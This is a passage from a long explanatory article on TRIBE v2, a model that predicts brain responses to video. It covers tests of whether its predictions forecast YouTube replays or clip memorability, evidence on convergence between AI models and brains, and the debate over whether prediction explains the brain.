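*U*ᵢₒ = *V*ₐₒ + *V*ᵢₒ

where *V*ₐₒ is the part that people share and *V*ᵢₒ is the part that is particular to that person. A forecast for a whole market needs mainly the shared part. The researchers reanalysed the crowdfunding and YouTube scans and compared them with the choices of 2,956 and 992 people online. Accumbens activity forecast those choices even when the online group differed from the scanned volunteers in age, income and the like, while the volunteers' own choices worked only for crowdfunding, and only when the two groups were similar. Accumbens responses were also more alike from person to person than responses in the medial prefrontal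 cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to weigh up a decision.

If the useful signal is the one people share, a model that predicts only the average brain's response loses little by ignoring individual differences. But that signal is in the accumbens, which lies below the cortex, and the released TRIBE v2 predicts activity in the cortex. The model does cover the medial prefrontal cortex, but activity there predicted the scanned volunteers' choices and not the online crowd's. A "virality score" built on TRIBE v2 and offered on Replicate, a site for running AI models, still gives its largest weight to "reward" as estimated from frontal regions of the cortex. Its description calls the score a heuristic, not a scientific measurement.

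The cortex may contain a weaker version of the signal. Once Tong and colleagues accounted for activity in the accumbens in the YouTube study, greater activity in the anterior insula, a part of the cortex linked to anxiety and arousal, was associated with fewer views.

### Predicted activity and YouTube replays

In July 2026, two outside researchers tested the released model on 48 YouTube videos. YouTube shows a "most replayed" curve for popular videos, which rises at the moments that viewers go back to. The researchers ran one minute of each video through TRIBE v2 and reduced the predicted brain map for each second to a single number, the global field power. In its usual form this is the standard deviation across the map:

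GFP(*t*) = √[(1/*N*) Σₚ (*ŷ*ₚ(*t*) − *ȳ*(*t*))²]

where *ŷ*ₚ(*t*) is the predicted activity at point *p*, *ȳ*(*t*) is the average over all points, and *N* is the number of points. The number is high when some areas are far above their usual level and others far below.

Replay curves depend heavily on position. Many are highest near the start, whatever the video shows, and predicted brain activity can also change systematically after a clip begins. Two curves that both fall over time will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. A partial correlation corrects for this. If *x* is the predicted activity, *y* the replays and *z* the position in the video, then

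*r*ₓᵧ.𝓏 = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)]

If activity and replays each correlate with position at −0.6, and with each other at 0.36, the top of the fraction is 0.36 − (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0. The partial correlation is therefore zero, and position explains the whole correlation between activity and replays.

After such a correction, the correlation between predicted activity and replays was 0.058, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The predictions did no better than simple measures of loudness and motion. In an early trial with only music videos, the uncorrected correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, so without the correction the predictions could have appeared to work. The researchers also tested separate brain networks and the cortical areas associated with value and salience, and found no link to replays there either.

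The replay curves are reliable enough for a fair test. Two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.82, so a perfect forecast could reach about 0.9 (the square root of 0.82). The researchers could rule out a correlation above 0.14, but even that would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation, as much as the EEG study of film trailers found with real brains. The result therefore excludes a commercially impressive forecast but not a very weak one.

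### Why a correlation of 0.47 disappeared

Global field power discards most of the predicted map, so the researchers also trained a readout to find the pattern of activity that best matched the replays. They trained it on 47 videos, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every video. The correlation was 0.47, which would have been a strong result.

They had corrected for position with a quadratic curve, which can change direction only once. Replay curves share a more complicated shape, such as a peak at the opening followed by a dip and a plateau. The readout could learn this shape from 47 videos and reproduce it for the 48th without any information about that video's content, as long as roughly how much of the clip had passed could be inferred from the predicted activity. d'Ascoli and colleagues had a similar problem in training, when the model raised its score by tracking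 the scanner's slow drift.

To expose the artefact, the researchers used a more flexible correction and then compared each forecast with the replay curves of other videos. A forecast that depends on a video's content should fit that video's replay curve better than the others.

| Readout trained on | Correlation with the right video | Correlation with the wrong videos |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted brain activity | 0.14 | 0.15 |
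| The model's video features | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Video features extracted a second way | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The forecast from predicted brain activity fitted any video equally well. The video features may contain a little information about the particular video, but the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.06 with one set of features and 0.004 with the other). If they do, TRIBE v2 lost that information when it converted the features into predicted brain activity.

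The two researchers also tested whether the similarity between different people's predicted brain responses tracks replays. *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception* describes EEG recordings of 20 people watching the same videos, in which the similarity between viewers' responses predicted how engaged people were from moment to moment. The released TRIBE v2 predicts only an average response, so the researchers built their own linear models of the four Courtois volunteers and measured how similar the four predicted responses were. That similarity didn't track replays either (*r* = −0.04).

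That failure isn't surprising. Viewers' responses probably diverge during dull scenes because their minds wander in different directions. A model that receives only the video can't reproduce those differences.

The study was limited to one minute per video, and in half of the videos that minute contained 20 or fewer points of the replay curve. Only popular videos have such a curve, so the study could not compare them with unpopular ones. People also replay moments for reasons unrelated to enjoyment, such as a missed word or a chapter marker. The released model doesn't cover the accumbens, where the earlier studies found their signal. The result is strong evidence against using the released model to find a video's most replayed moments, but weaker evidence about whether a version that covered the accumbens could forecast which of two new videos will be more popular.

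### Can it forecast which clips people remember?

Some clips are easier to remember than others, and people largely agree on which. Another study from July 2026 used two collections of short videos with known memorability scores, Memento10k and VideoMem. Its author used ridge regression to forecast the scores in two ways, once from TRIBE v2's predicted brain activity and once from the V-JEPA 2 video features that the model starts from. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the forecast ranking of the clips with the true one:

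| Dataset | Clips | From video features | From predicted brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | 499 | 0.594 | 0.544 |
| VideoMem | 820 | 0.368 | 0.415 |

The middle column shows that the conversion to brain activity made the forecast worse on Memento10k and better on VideoMem. Without that column, both results would look like a success for predicted brain activity. The reversal is probably not due to chance, because the two gaps differ by 0.097 (95 per cent interval from 0.032 to 0.160) and the order stayed the same in all ten random divisions of the data.

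Forecasts trained on one collection and tested on the other were just as inconsistent. Predicted activity led by 0.076 when the author trained on Memento10k and tested on VideoMem, but trailed by 0.311 in the other direction. Testing only the first direction could have suggested that brain-like features generalise better.

The hypothesis the author specified in advance failed. The reversal emerged from later analyses, so it needs a test on new data. VideoMem's clips are longer and show different things, but two datasets are too few to tell what causes the reversal.

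On Memento10k, adding predicted activity to the video features raised the score only from 0.59 to 0.61. The extra information was spread over all 148 cortical regions the author examined. It was slightly stronger in the visual areas on the underside of the brain that scanner studies associate with memorable images (0.179 against 0.171 elsewhere), but the difference was too small to count as rediscovering those areas. Changes in predicted activity during a clip did not help. A three-second clip yields only three or four predictions, too few to track the brain's late response to a memorable image, which occurs between a quarter and just over half a second after the image appears.

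### Why the model's own inputs are the right comparison

A real scan measures something that isn't in the video, namely how a viewer reacted to it. TRIBE v2 computes its prediction entirely from the stimulus, so it cannot add a measurement of the viewer. Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality. If *M* is how memorable a clip is, *X* is the set of features that enter the model, and *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*) is the predicted activity, then

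*I*(*M*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *X*)

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about the other. Nothing the model does to the features can increase what they reveal about memorability.

Predicted activity could still win on VideoMem because the rule limits only how much information it contains, and that information may be easier for a simple method to extract. Suppose that memorability depends on some property of a clip that changes the video features by only 0.1, while other properties change them by 1. Ridge regression needs a weight ten times as large to use the weak property, and since it penalises the square of each weight, the penalty is 100 times as large. If brains respond strongly to that property, TRIBE v2 will have learned to amplify it, and the regression can then use it with a smaller weight and so a smaller penalty. In this way, what the model learned from 25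 people's scans can be a useful guide to which features matter to brains in general.

The control in the memorability comparison may have been incomplete, because it contained only the video features. If TRIBE v2 also received a clip's soundtrack, the predicted activity could contain information from the sound that the control lacked. A complete control would include every input the model received.

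*Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) shows that TRIBE v2's predicted brain activity preserves some information about the language of a headline. The study used a language model to write headlines with chosen linguistic properties, ran them through TRIBE v2, and recovered those properties from the predicted brain maps. The paper suggests uses in neuromarketing and audience modelling, but acknowledges that all the brain responses were synthetic. The experiment did not test whether readers would click on the headlines.

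No published study appears to show that TRIBE v2's predictions forecast sales, views or replays better than the features that go into it. A good test is already possible, because Tong and colleagues have published their data. Researchers could train the subcortical version of the model, run it on the same 32 videos, and compare how well the real accumbens activity, the predicted activity and the model's inputs each forecast the videos' popularity. With so few videos, a correlation would have to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so detecting a modest effect would require more videos.

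## Does its success mean that AI models and brains work alike?

No. TRIBE v2's accuracy shows that embeddings from AI models contain much of the information that shapes the brain's response to a film or a story. It is weak evidence that the brain processes this information in the same way, because a transformer and an output layer trained on brain scans convert the embeddings into predictions. Studies that compare AI models with brains more directly find a partial resemblance.

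### Where the idea came from

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), the network matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. These results suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped that part of the brain, and that better AI would lead to better models of vision.

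Huth and colleagues did something similar for language in 2016. They described each word by the words that tend to occur near it, and mapped which parts of the cortex respond to which kinds of meaning as people listened to stories. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain data. In 2022, Caucheteux and King compared many language models with brain recordings and concluded that the two "partially converge". King later co-wrote the TRIBE v2 paper.

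Some researchers now make a bolder claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), that networks trained on enough varied data end up with the same internal representation, whatever their design, because they all model the same world. Mineault (2026) points out in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that if this were also true of brains, neuroscientists could just wait for AI to improve.

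The most careful evidence that AI models and brains converge comes from Meta. Earlier studies mostly compared finished models that differed in many ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained versions of one vision model, DINOv3, that differed in size, amount of training and type of images. All three factors affected how closely the model resembled the brain. Training raised the largest model's average correlation with fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09, and models trained on everyday photographs were more brain-like than those trained on satellite or microscope images.

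The order of processing matched too. The model's early layers best predicted early visual areas and its late layers best predicted areas further forward in the brain, although the correlation between layer and distance was only about 0.4. During training, the model came to resemble early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex much later.

Increasing model size from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.096 to 0.107. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) describes an objection that larger models may have an unfair advantage, because greater depth or width can inflate similarity scores.

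Broader surveys provide similar evidence. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared more than 600 language and vision models with human brain activity and found that models became more brain-like before their performance improved. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that the vision models most similar to the brain are also most similar to each other and perform best on new material.

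### What do the maps of words, sound and pictures show?

When Meta's researchers retrained TRIBE v2 on one type of input at a time, the best input for each region was mostly the one a textbook would suggest:

| Input | Where it gave the best predictions |
|---|---|
| Sound | Near the auditory cortex |
| Pictures | Occipital and parietal cortex |
| Words | Language areas and much of the prefrontal cortex |

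This is reassuring about the model, but the result also depends on the AI models that supply the embeddings. Llama's embeddings cover minutes of earlier dialogue, while V-JEPA 2's cover only seconds of video. Text may therefore predict responses in the prefrontal cortex best partly because its embeddings cover more time, and not because of anything specific to language.

d'Ascoli and colleagues take the gain from combining all three inputs, which reaches 50 per cent near the temporal-parietal-occipital junction and is smaller in the prefrontal cortex, as a sign that the model captures interactions between the senses. But a gain of this size doesn't require any interaction. Suppose that sound alone and pictures alone each predict an area's activity at a correlation of 0.2, so each accounts for 4 per cent of the variation. If their contributions are unrelated, the two together account for 8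 per cent, and the correlation is

√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28

That is a gain of 41 per cent from simple addition. With three such inputs, it would be 73 per cent. A better test would add up the predictions of the three single-input versions, with the best weights for each area, and check whether the full model still does better.

### Five familiar networks in the output layer

d'Ascoli and colleagues also looked for structure inside the trained model using independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals. If two microphones each record a mixture of two people talking, ICA looks for the combinations of the recordings that are as statistically independent as possible, which usually recovers the two voices.

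Here the mixtures were brain maps. The output layer for the average person contains one map for each signal from the transformer, showing how strongly that signal affects each point on the cortex. The researchers used ICA to approximate every map as a mixture of five underlying ones:

map*ₖ* ≈ *a*ₖ,₁ *S*₁ + *a*ₖ,₂ *S*₂ + … + *a*ₖ,₅ *S*₅

The five underlying maps, *S*₁ to *S*₅, resembled the primary auditory cortex, the language network, the motion area, the visual system and the default mode network. The researchers checked this by correlating them with maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines the results of many published brain-imaging studies by keyword. Each of the five maps matched one network well.

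The paper calls these the "top five components", but ICA doesn't rank its components, and the researchers chose the number five. If they had chosen ten, some of the maps might have been less familiar.

A more serious problem is that the output layer learned from brain scans. If *Z* contains the transformer's signals over time and *Y* contains the measured scans, the least-squares solution for the weights is

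*W* = (*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹ *Z*ᵀ*Y*

Every map in *W* is therefore a weighted sum of real scans. Meta trained the layer gradually instead of using this formula, but the weights still come largely from the scans. Activity in areas of the same brain network rises and falls together, so those areas tend to get similar weights even if the AI features are organised quite differently. Neuroscientists have long found such networks in scans of resting people, without using an AI model.

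So the components are good evidence that TRIBE v2 learned a realistic map of the cortex, but not that Llama or V-JEPA 2 contains anything like a default mode network. Running the same analysis on the scans themselves and on the linear baseline would help. If the same five networks appeared, little of the result would be due to the transformer.

### Why prediction is a lenient test

Raugel and colleagues define a representation as "linearly readable information", meaning information that a weighted sum can extract. TRIBE v2 doesn't meet this standard, because its transformer can compute things that the embeddings don't directly represent.

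Suppose that *x* is 1 when a voice is audible and −1 when it isn't, and *y* is 1 when a mouth is moving and −1 when it isn't. A brain area that responds when the two match has activity *xy*. If all four combinations are equally common, *xy* is uncorrelated with both *x* and *y*, so no weighted sum of the two can predict it. But a transformer that gets *x* and *y* from the embeddings can learn from brain scans to multiply them, and so predict the area perfectly.

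TRIBE v2's lead over the linear baseline therefore counts against the simplest version of convergence, in which brain activity is just a weighted mixture of AI features. d'Ascoli and colleagues also write that a linear relation between the two is "known not to be true". But the lead doesn't measure how much brain activity and AI features differ, because the baseline could use only nine seconds of the film and the blood response is itself not perfectly linear. Even a perfect model of the neurons might need some correction to match a scan.

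Linear prediction is also a lenient test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans from BoldMoments, one of the datasets used to train TRIBE v2. The V-JEPA 2 family, which supplies TRIBE v2's video embeddings, scored highest overall. But very different models did about equally well, and in almost every brain area the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did.

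The researchers then applied a stricter test. Each visual area resembles some areas more than others, and this pattern is similar from person to person. A model that works like a given area should have the same pattern. In a made-up example, V1's activity matches V2 at 0.8, the motion area at 0.4 and the face area at 0.2. A model layer that matches all three at 0.5 is a poor model of V1, even if it is useful for prediction. Every model fell short of real brains on this test, and the V-JEPA models did badly in most areas. Höfling and colleagues explain that V-JEPA's features can predict early and late visual areas about equally well, which a true model of an early area shouldn't be able to do.

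A model can also predict brain activity better than brain activity predicts the model's features. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which Muzellec and Kar used recordings from monkeys' IT cortex to predict the features of vision models. The models predicted the neurons' responses fairly well, explaining about half of the variance, according to *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), but the neurons predicted many of the models' features poorly. When the comparison was between two monkeys' brains, each predicted the other about equally well.

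For example, if a brain area carries two signals and a model has the same two plus 98 unrelated ones, the model predicts the area perfectly, while the area predicts only 2 per cent of the model's features. Some of the features it doesn't predict might exist elsewhere in the brain, since the recordings came from one region. But Muzellec and Kar also found that the features shared with the brain were better at predicting behaviour, which suggests that many of the model's other features play little part in how primates recognise objects.

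### How can a text model predict the auditory cortex?

A model can also predict a brain area's activity for the wrong reason. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) cites her own research showing that language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which responds to the sounds of speech.

The language model can predict the auditory cortex's responses because longer words usually have more sounds. The auditory cortex responds to the sounds and the model represents the number of letters, so the two are correlated. When Toneva's group disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict those responses.

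Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, tested this kind of shortcut systematically. Six people read and listened to the same stories in a scanner. The researchers used regression to remove simple features, such as the number of letters or speech sounds, from the models' embeddings, then measured how well the remainder predicted brain activity:

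| Type of model | Early auditory cortex | Later language areas |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Simple features explain the whole match | Most of the match remains |
| Speech | Much of the match remains | Simple features explain the whole match |

The results for text models in the language areas support convergence, because something beyond word length must account for the match. But the results for speech models are a reason for caution, because a speech model can predict the language areas without representing much of what the words mean.

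TRIBE v2 could benefit from similar shortcuts. Its text input contains only zeros when nobody is speaking, so even a version trained on words alone gets information about when someone is speaking. This may help explain why both words and sound predict activity in the upper temporal lobe. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report repeating their comparison with such simple features removed.

Language models can predict how the human visual cortex responds to a photograph, and *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) found very similar results when it applied the same method to macaques. Some researchers took the human result as a sign that language shapes human vision, but monkeys don't have language, so the match probably reflects what is in the picture.

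### Are better AI models becoming more like the brain?

AI models apparently don't recognise objects the way brains do. Linsley and colleagues found that as vision models became more accurate, they better matched neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, but only until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. At that point the best models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate models explained less. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperforms people on the test, matched the neurons no better than a small model from 2019.

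The newer models also seem to rely on different clues than people do. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, then compared these with the parts that most affected each model's answer. The most accurate models often used backgrounds, textures or printed labels. When the researchers trained models to use the same parts as people, the match with IT neurons improved again, so the decline isn't inevitable for neural networks.

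This seems to contradict Raugel and colleagues, who found that bigger models are more brain-like, but both results could be correct. Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of different models with neurons in IT, one part of the monkey brain. Raugel and colleagues compared versions of one model with the whole human cortex, and size helped mainly in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. A model's match with those areas could improve while its match with IT stays the same or gets worse.

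*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an fMRI study of sentences that contain the same words but mean different things, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Language models organised the meanings of these sentences quite differently from the brain.

Supporters of convergence can reasonably reply that brains and AI models may share a core of important features even if each has many others. Mineault, who treats convergence as the default and lists the exceptions, thinks this explains why some studies find a few dimensions common to brains and many networks, while Muzellec and Kar find many that are specific to the models. Methods that give most weight to the strongest dimensions will mainly detect the shared ones. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*. They found that removing a small subset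 of features from models that process video, sound and text together made predictions of brain activity worse. Their brain-prediction models also ranked first on the unfamiliar films of the Algonauts test.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, accept that there is a shared core but argue that systems develop similar representations because they face similar demands, not because there is one best way to represent the world. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and a bigger brain wouldn't give it human vision. Many differences between systems are also systematic. Standard vision models, for example, rely more on texture and people more on shape. If such differences were just errors in approximating one best representation, they should be haphazard.

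Meta's results fit this explanation well. DINOv3 became more brain-like when trained on everyday photographs, which resemble what people see, than when trained on satellite images. A strong version of the Platonic hypothesis could still hold if much more data eventually removed this difference, but that hasn't happened in current models.

### Changing a model to see what matters

Toneva suggests treating AI models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies. Researchers didn't design mice or language models to test a theory of the brain, and they have to find out how either one works before they can learn much from it. But language models are much easier to alter. Researchers can remove one kind of information from a model and see whether the match with the brain disappears, as Toneva's group did with word length.

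*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) used this approach to produce perhaps the best evidence for convergence in language. The researchers trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. An added output layer tried to predict people's brain scans from each model's embeddings, and training changed the embeddings to make this harder. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies the same way but with the scans in the wrong order, which left the match with the brain largely intact.

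The altered models did worse than the comparison models across more than 200 language tests, especially tests of grammar and meaning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed how well the models matched the brain and observed the effect. The result was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed statistical significance on one dataset and was inconsistent on the other.

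Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for good language ability. Their experiment more directly shows that brains and language models depend on some of the same information. A model that loses information about grammar will do worse on grammar tests and probably also predict the brain less well, even if it handles grammar differently from the brain. The altered models could still predict words about as well as the comparison models, so word prediction alone, at least on these texts, doesn't seem to require a model to be brain-like.

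Researchers can also continue a model's training with brain recordings, so that its embeddings predict those recordings better. RABBiT uses this method, called "brain-tuning", but TRIBE v2 does not. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) reports that the method improved how three families of speech models handle meaning. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), tuning on several people's scans improved the match with the brain by up to 50 per cent and needed a fifth as much fMRI data.

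Toneva hopes researchers can examine tuned models to find features of speech that the auditory cortex uses but nobody has identified yet. She acknowledges that tuning a large model takes more brain data than most studies collect, and that it is still unclear how best to match parts of a model to parts of the brain.

If a model has been tuned on brain scans, its similarity to the brain is no longer evidence that AI and brains converge on their own. It is more informative if tuning also improves the model's performance on language tasks that involve no brain data, because this suggests that the scans contained something useful that the model hadn't learned from speech alone.

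## Do models that predict the brain help to explain it?

Models that predict brain responses can help to explain them, but prediction alone is not an explanation. Researchers can use TRIBE v2 to estimate how a brain area will respond, but not to find out how the brain produces that response. Neuroscientists disagree about whether better predictions will lead to an explanation, and about what would count as one.

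### The debate between Brunton and Mineault

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and Patrick Mineault. According to The Transmitter, they debate whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body. Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026, and several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that more brain data will keep improving them.

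The Society for Neuroscience's programme, *Featured Panel Sessions*, summarises both sides of a live debate between Brunton and Mineault on 15 November. Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies, so studying neural computation without a body limits what researchers can learn. Mineault replies that foundation models are creating a data ecosystem in which prediction can give insight into mechanisms.

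Mineault does not expect bigger models to do this on their own. In a blog post the next day, Mineault noted that vision models' scores on brain data have stayed about the same for ten years, and concluded that these models and brains are not converging. The debate article treats this as an opportunity, because if capable networks and brains should resemble each other by default, their differences may reveal what is special about the brain.

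On this view, TRIBE v2's failures could be more informative than its successes. But without a noise ceiling for v2, a low score in the frontal cortex could mean either that the brain does something there that the AI models do not, or that the recordings are noisy.

### Why might an explanation need a body?

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* sets out the argument for embodiment, the idea that the body shapes how the brain works. One reason is feedback. Simple models of vision run in one direction, from the eye through a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus to the visual cortex, but most of the relay station's inputs come from places other than the eye, including the visual cortex. Another reason is that animals change what they sense by moving.

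The essay gives the example of a video in which a dead trout swims upstream towards a rock. The shape of its body and the eddies behind the rock produce the movement. A network could therefore learn to control a swimming fish in a way that has little to do with how the fish's brain does it, because the brain may not need to control everything the network controls.

TRIBE v2 includes none of this feedback. If *x* is the stimulus, *y* the brain activity and *a* the person's action, a minimal model of someone acting in the world needs three equations:

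*y*(*t*) = *f*(*x* up to *t*)

*a*(*t*) = *h*(*y*(*t*))

*x*(*t* + 1) = *g*(*a*(*t*), state of the world)

TRIBE v2 has only *f*, but even a person lying in a scanner uses the other two. For example, a viewer who looks from an actor's face to a knife on the table changes the image that reaches the brain a moment later.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from mice of how much an animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed matter for predicting its brain activity. The paper's model of the mouse visual cortex receives these measurements as well as the video. Removing the part that handles eye position lowered accuracy by 2.3 per cent, and removing the part that handles running and pupil size lowered it by 2.8 per cent.

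These losses are small, so a model can predict visual areas fairly well without much information about the body. But the mice had their heads fixed and watched videos that their actions did not affect. Brunton's argument is strongest for animals that act on their surroundings, so this result leaves it largely untested.

The fruit fly may be the best animal to test it in. Researchers have mapped the connections between neurons in the fly's brain and nerve cord, and can now join simulated neurons to a simulated body. They could study how a virtual fly keeps walking on uneven ground, and which parts of the solution come from its neurons and which from its legs.

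### Accurate predictions from the wrong theory

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that even perfect predictions would not be an explanation. Their example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well but wrongly described them as moving on circles upon circles, called epicycles.

AI models can do something similar. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to infer the force of gravity, the law implied by its predictions changed with the subset of data they examined.

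A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose a planet moves steadily around a circle, and *x* is its position along one axis at regular intervals. Then

next *x* = 2 cos(*θ*) × current *x* − previous *x*

where *θ* is the angle the planet travels between readings. A program can estimate 2 cos(*θ*) from past positions and predict this planet perfectly, without representing mass, distance or gravity. Newton's laws add that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Astronomers can therefore calculate that a planet four times as far away as Earth takes √(4³) = 8 years to go round, even if nobody has observed it. The program has no past positions for that planet, so it can predict nothing.

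Serre and Pavlick also give an example from psychology. Centaur, an AI model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, predicts new participants' choices better than classical theories do. But critics found that it sometimes does so without information about the task, by relying on patterns in earlier choices. If someone has picked the left button five times, "left" is a good guess whatever the buttons mean. A person could not do the task that way. TRIBE v2's early tracking of scanner drift was a similar shortcut.

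Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald, "You can't explain one black box with another black box" (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*). Serre and Pavlick propose addressing this problem with interpretability research, which tries to work out how AI models reach their outputs. For instance, researchers have found a direction in a language model's internal numbers that represents "opposite". Adding it while the model processes "good" makes the model produce "bad", and adding a direction for Spanish makes it produce "bueno".

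This suggests an experiment on people. If brains organise concepts in the same way, the difference between the activity patterns for "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference for "hot" and "cold". The experiment would need real scans, because TRIBE v2 gets its information about word meanings mainly from Llama, and a positive result in a simulation might only reflect how Llama organises concepts.

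### Does a theory have to fit in someone's head?

The essay that describes the orbit experiment also defends a view of understanding in which a good theory compresses many observations into something short enough for a person to work through mentally. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical pulse of a neuron with four variables. Sodium flows in quickly, potassium flows out slowly, and together these flows produce the pulse. Anyone who knows this can work out roughly what should happen if a poison blocks the sodium.

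Nobody can reason this way with TRIBE v2's 177 million trained weights. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares this problem to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a map as large as their empire and find it useless.

TRIBE v2 is not quite such a map. Its training data, about 400 hours of scans with one value per second at each of 20,484 points, contain roughly 29 billion numbers, more than 160 for each of the model's weights. By that measure the model compresses the data considerably, though not into a form that people can read.

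*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* suggests that the public would probably be content with predictions from a model that nobody understands if they led to better drugs. The two main American science agencies receive more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times as much as the national arts endowment, and the essay argues that taxpayers probably don't pay this because they find theories beautiful. The counterargument is that understanding carries over to new problems. For example, Hubel and Wiesel's discovery that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles later inspired the neural networks used in computer vision.

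The author concludes that compressing data into theory remains a human task, at least for now. The orbit experiment supports this only weakly, because it tested a network trained to predict sequences, not an AI system that can write down candidate equations and check them against data. Such a system might find a compact theory in TRIBE v2's predictions, and people could then judge whether they understood it.

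### The case for TRIBE v2

d'Ascoli and colleagues see the problem of explanation differently. Neuroscience has advanced by dividing the brain into specialities, with separate experiments on motion, faces and written words, and the results are hard to put together. They argue that a single model of many kinds of stimuli could replace this patchwork, as AlphaFold did for predicting the shapes of proteins. They acknowledge that a deep network can hide the reasons for its predictions, but point to the familiar brain networks they found in the output layer as evidence that researchers can still interpret it.

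Having one model for video, sound and language helps researchers who study how the senses work together, but it is not the same as having one theory that explains them. An encyclopaedia, for example, covers many subjects without explaining them by a common principle. In *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, the columnist Naveen A made a similar point about TRIBE v2's networks, writing that a large-scale map of cognition does not reveal its mechanism.

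d'Ascoli and colleagues also expect more data to help, since accuracy had not levelled off. *Why neural foundation models work* offers a reason why pooling recordings from many brains should succeed. Neuroscientists increasingly find that groups of neurons produce collective patterns of activity, and that these patterns are similar in different animals doing the same thing. In monkeys comparing two stimuli, for example, there are no separate "what" and "when" neurons in the prefrontal cortex. The same neurons take part in both kinds of pattern. A model trained on several animals can learn what their patterns have in common.

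If that is right, the success of such models is itself a finding about brains. But the evidence comes mostly from recordings of individual neurons, and TRIBE v2 predicts fMRI responses, a much coarser signal. People who watch the same film will have similar fMRI responses partly because they see and hear the same things, regardless of what their individual neurons are doing.

### Is incompatible data the real obstacle?

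Supporters of large models want laboratories to pool much more of their data. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* calls for global archives of shared, standardised recordings. The "bitter lesson" is the idea from AI research that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* warns that scale will not be enough. Its author, a former director of the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility, which promotes data standards, argues that a model can learn biology only if it can tell biological differences from differences in method. Telling them apart requires shared file formats, standard experimental procedures and a record of what each measurement means. Neuroscience has made good progress only on the formats.

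Small details of recording method can greatly affect results. When researchers record from a neuron with a fluid-filled pipette, a small voltage arises where two fluids meet and can shift the reading by 10 to 15 millivolts. Some laboratories correct for this and others don't, and they often don't report whether they did. In work led by Shreejoy Tripathy, accounting for such differences in method raised the accuracy of identifying neuron types in new recordings from 48 to 81 per cent.

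The essay cites TRIBE v2 as a success of standardisation, but it repeats the error that Meta trained the model on about 720 people. It also credits UK Biobank, which is not among the model's eight datasets. The essay's author founded a company that developed one of the data platforms discussed in it. The general argument still applies well to TRIBE v2, because the scanner drift was the kind of technical variation that a model can fit as if it were biological.

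### Experimenting on the model

Perhaps the best argument that d'Ascoli and colleagues make for TRIBE v2 is that researchers can experiment on it. Toneva's proposal to treat AI models as model organisms is based on the same idea.

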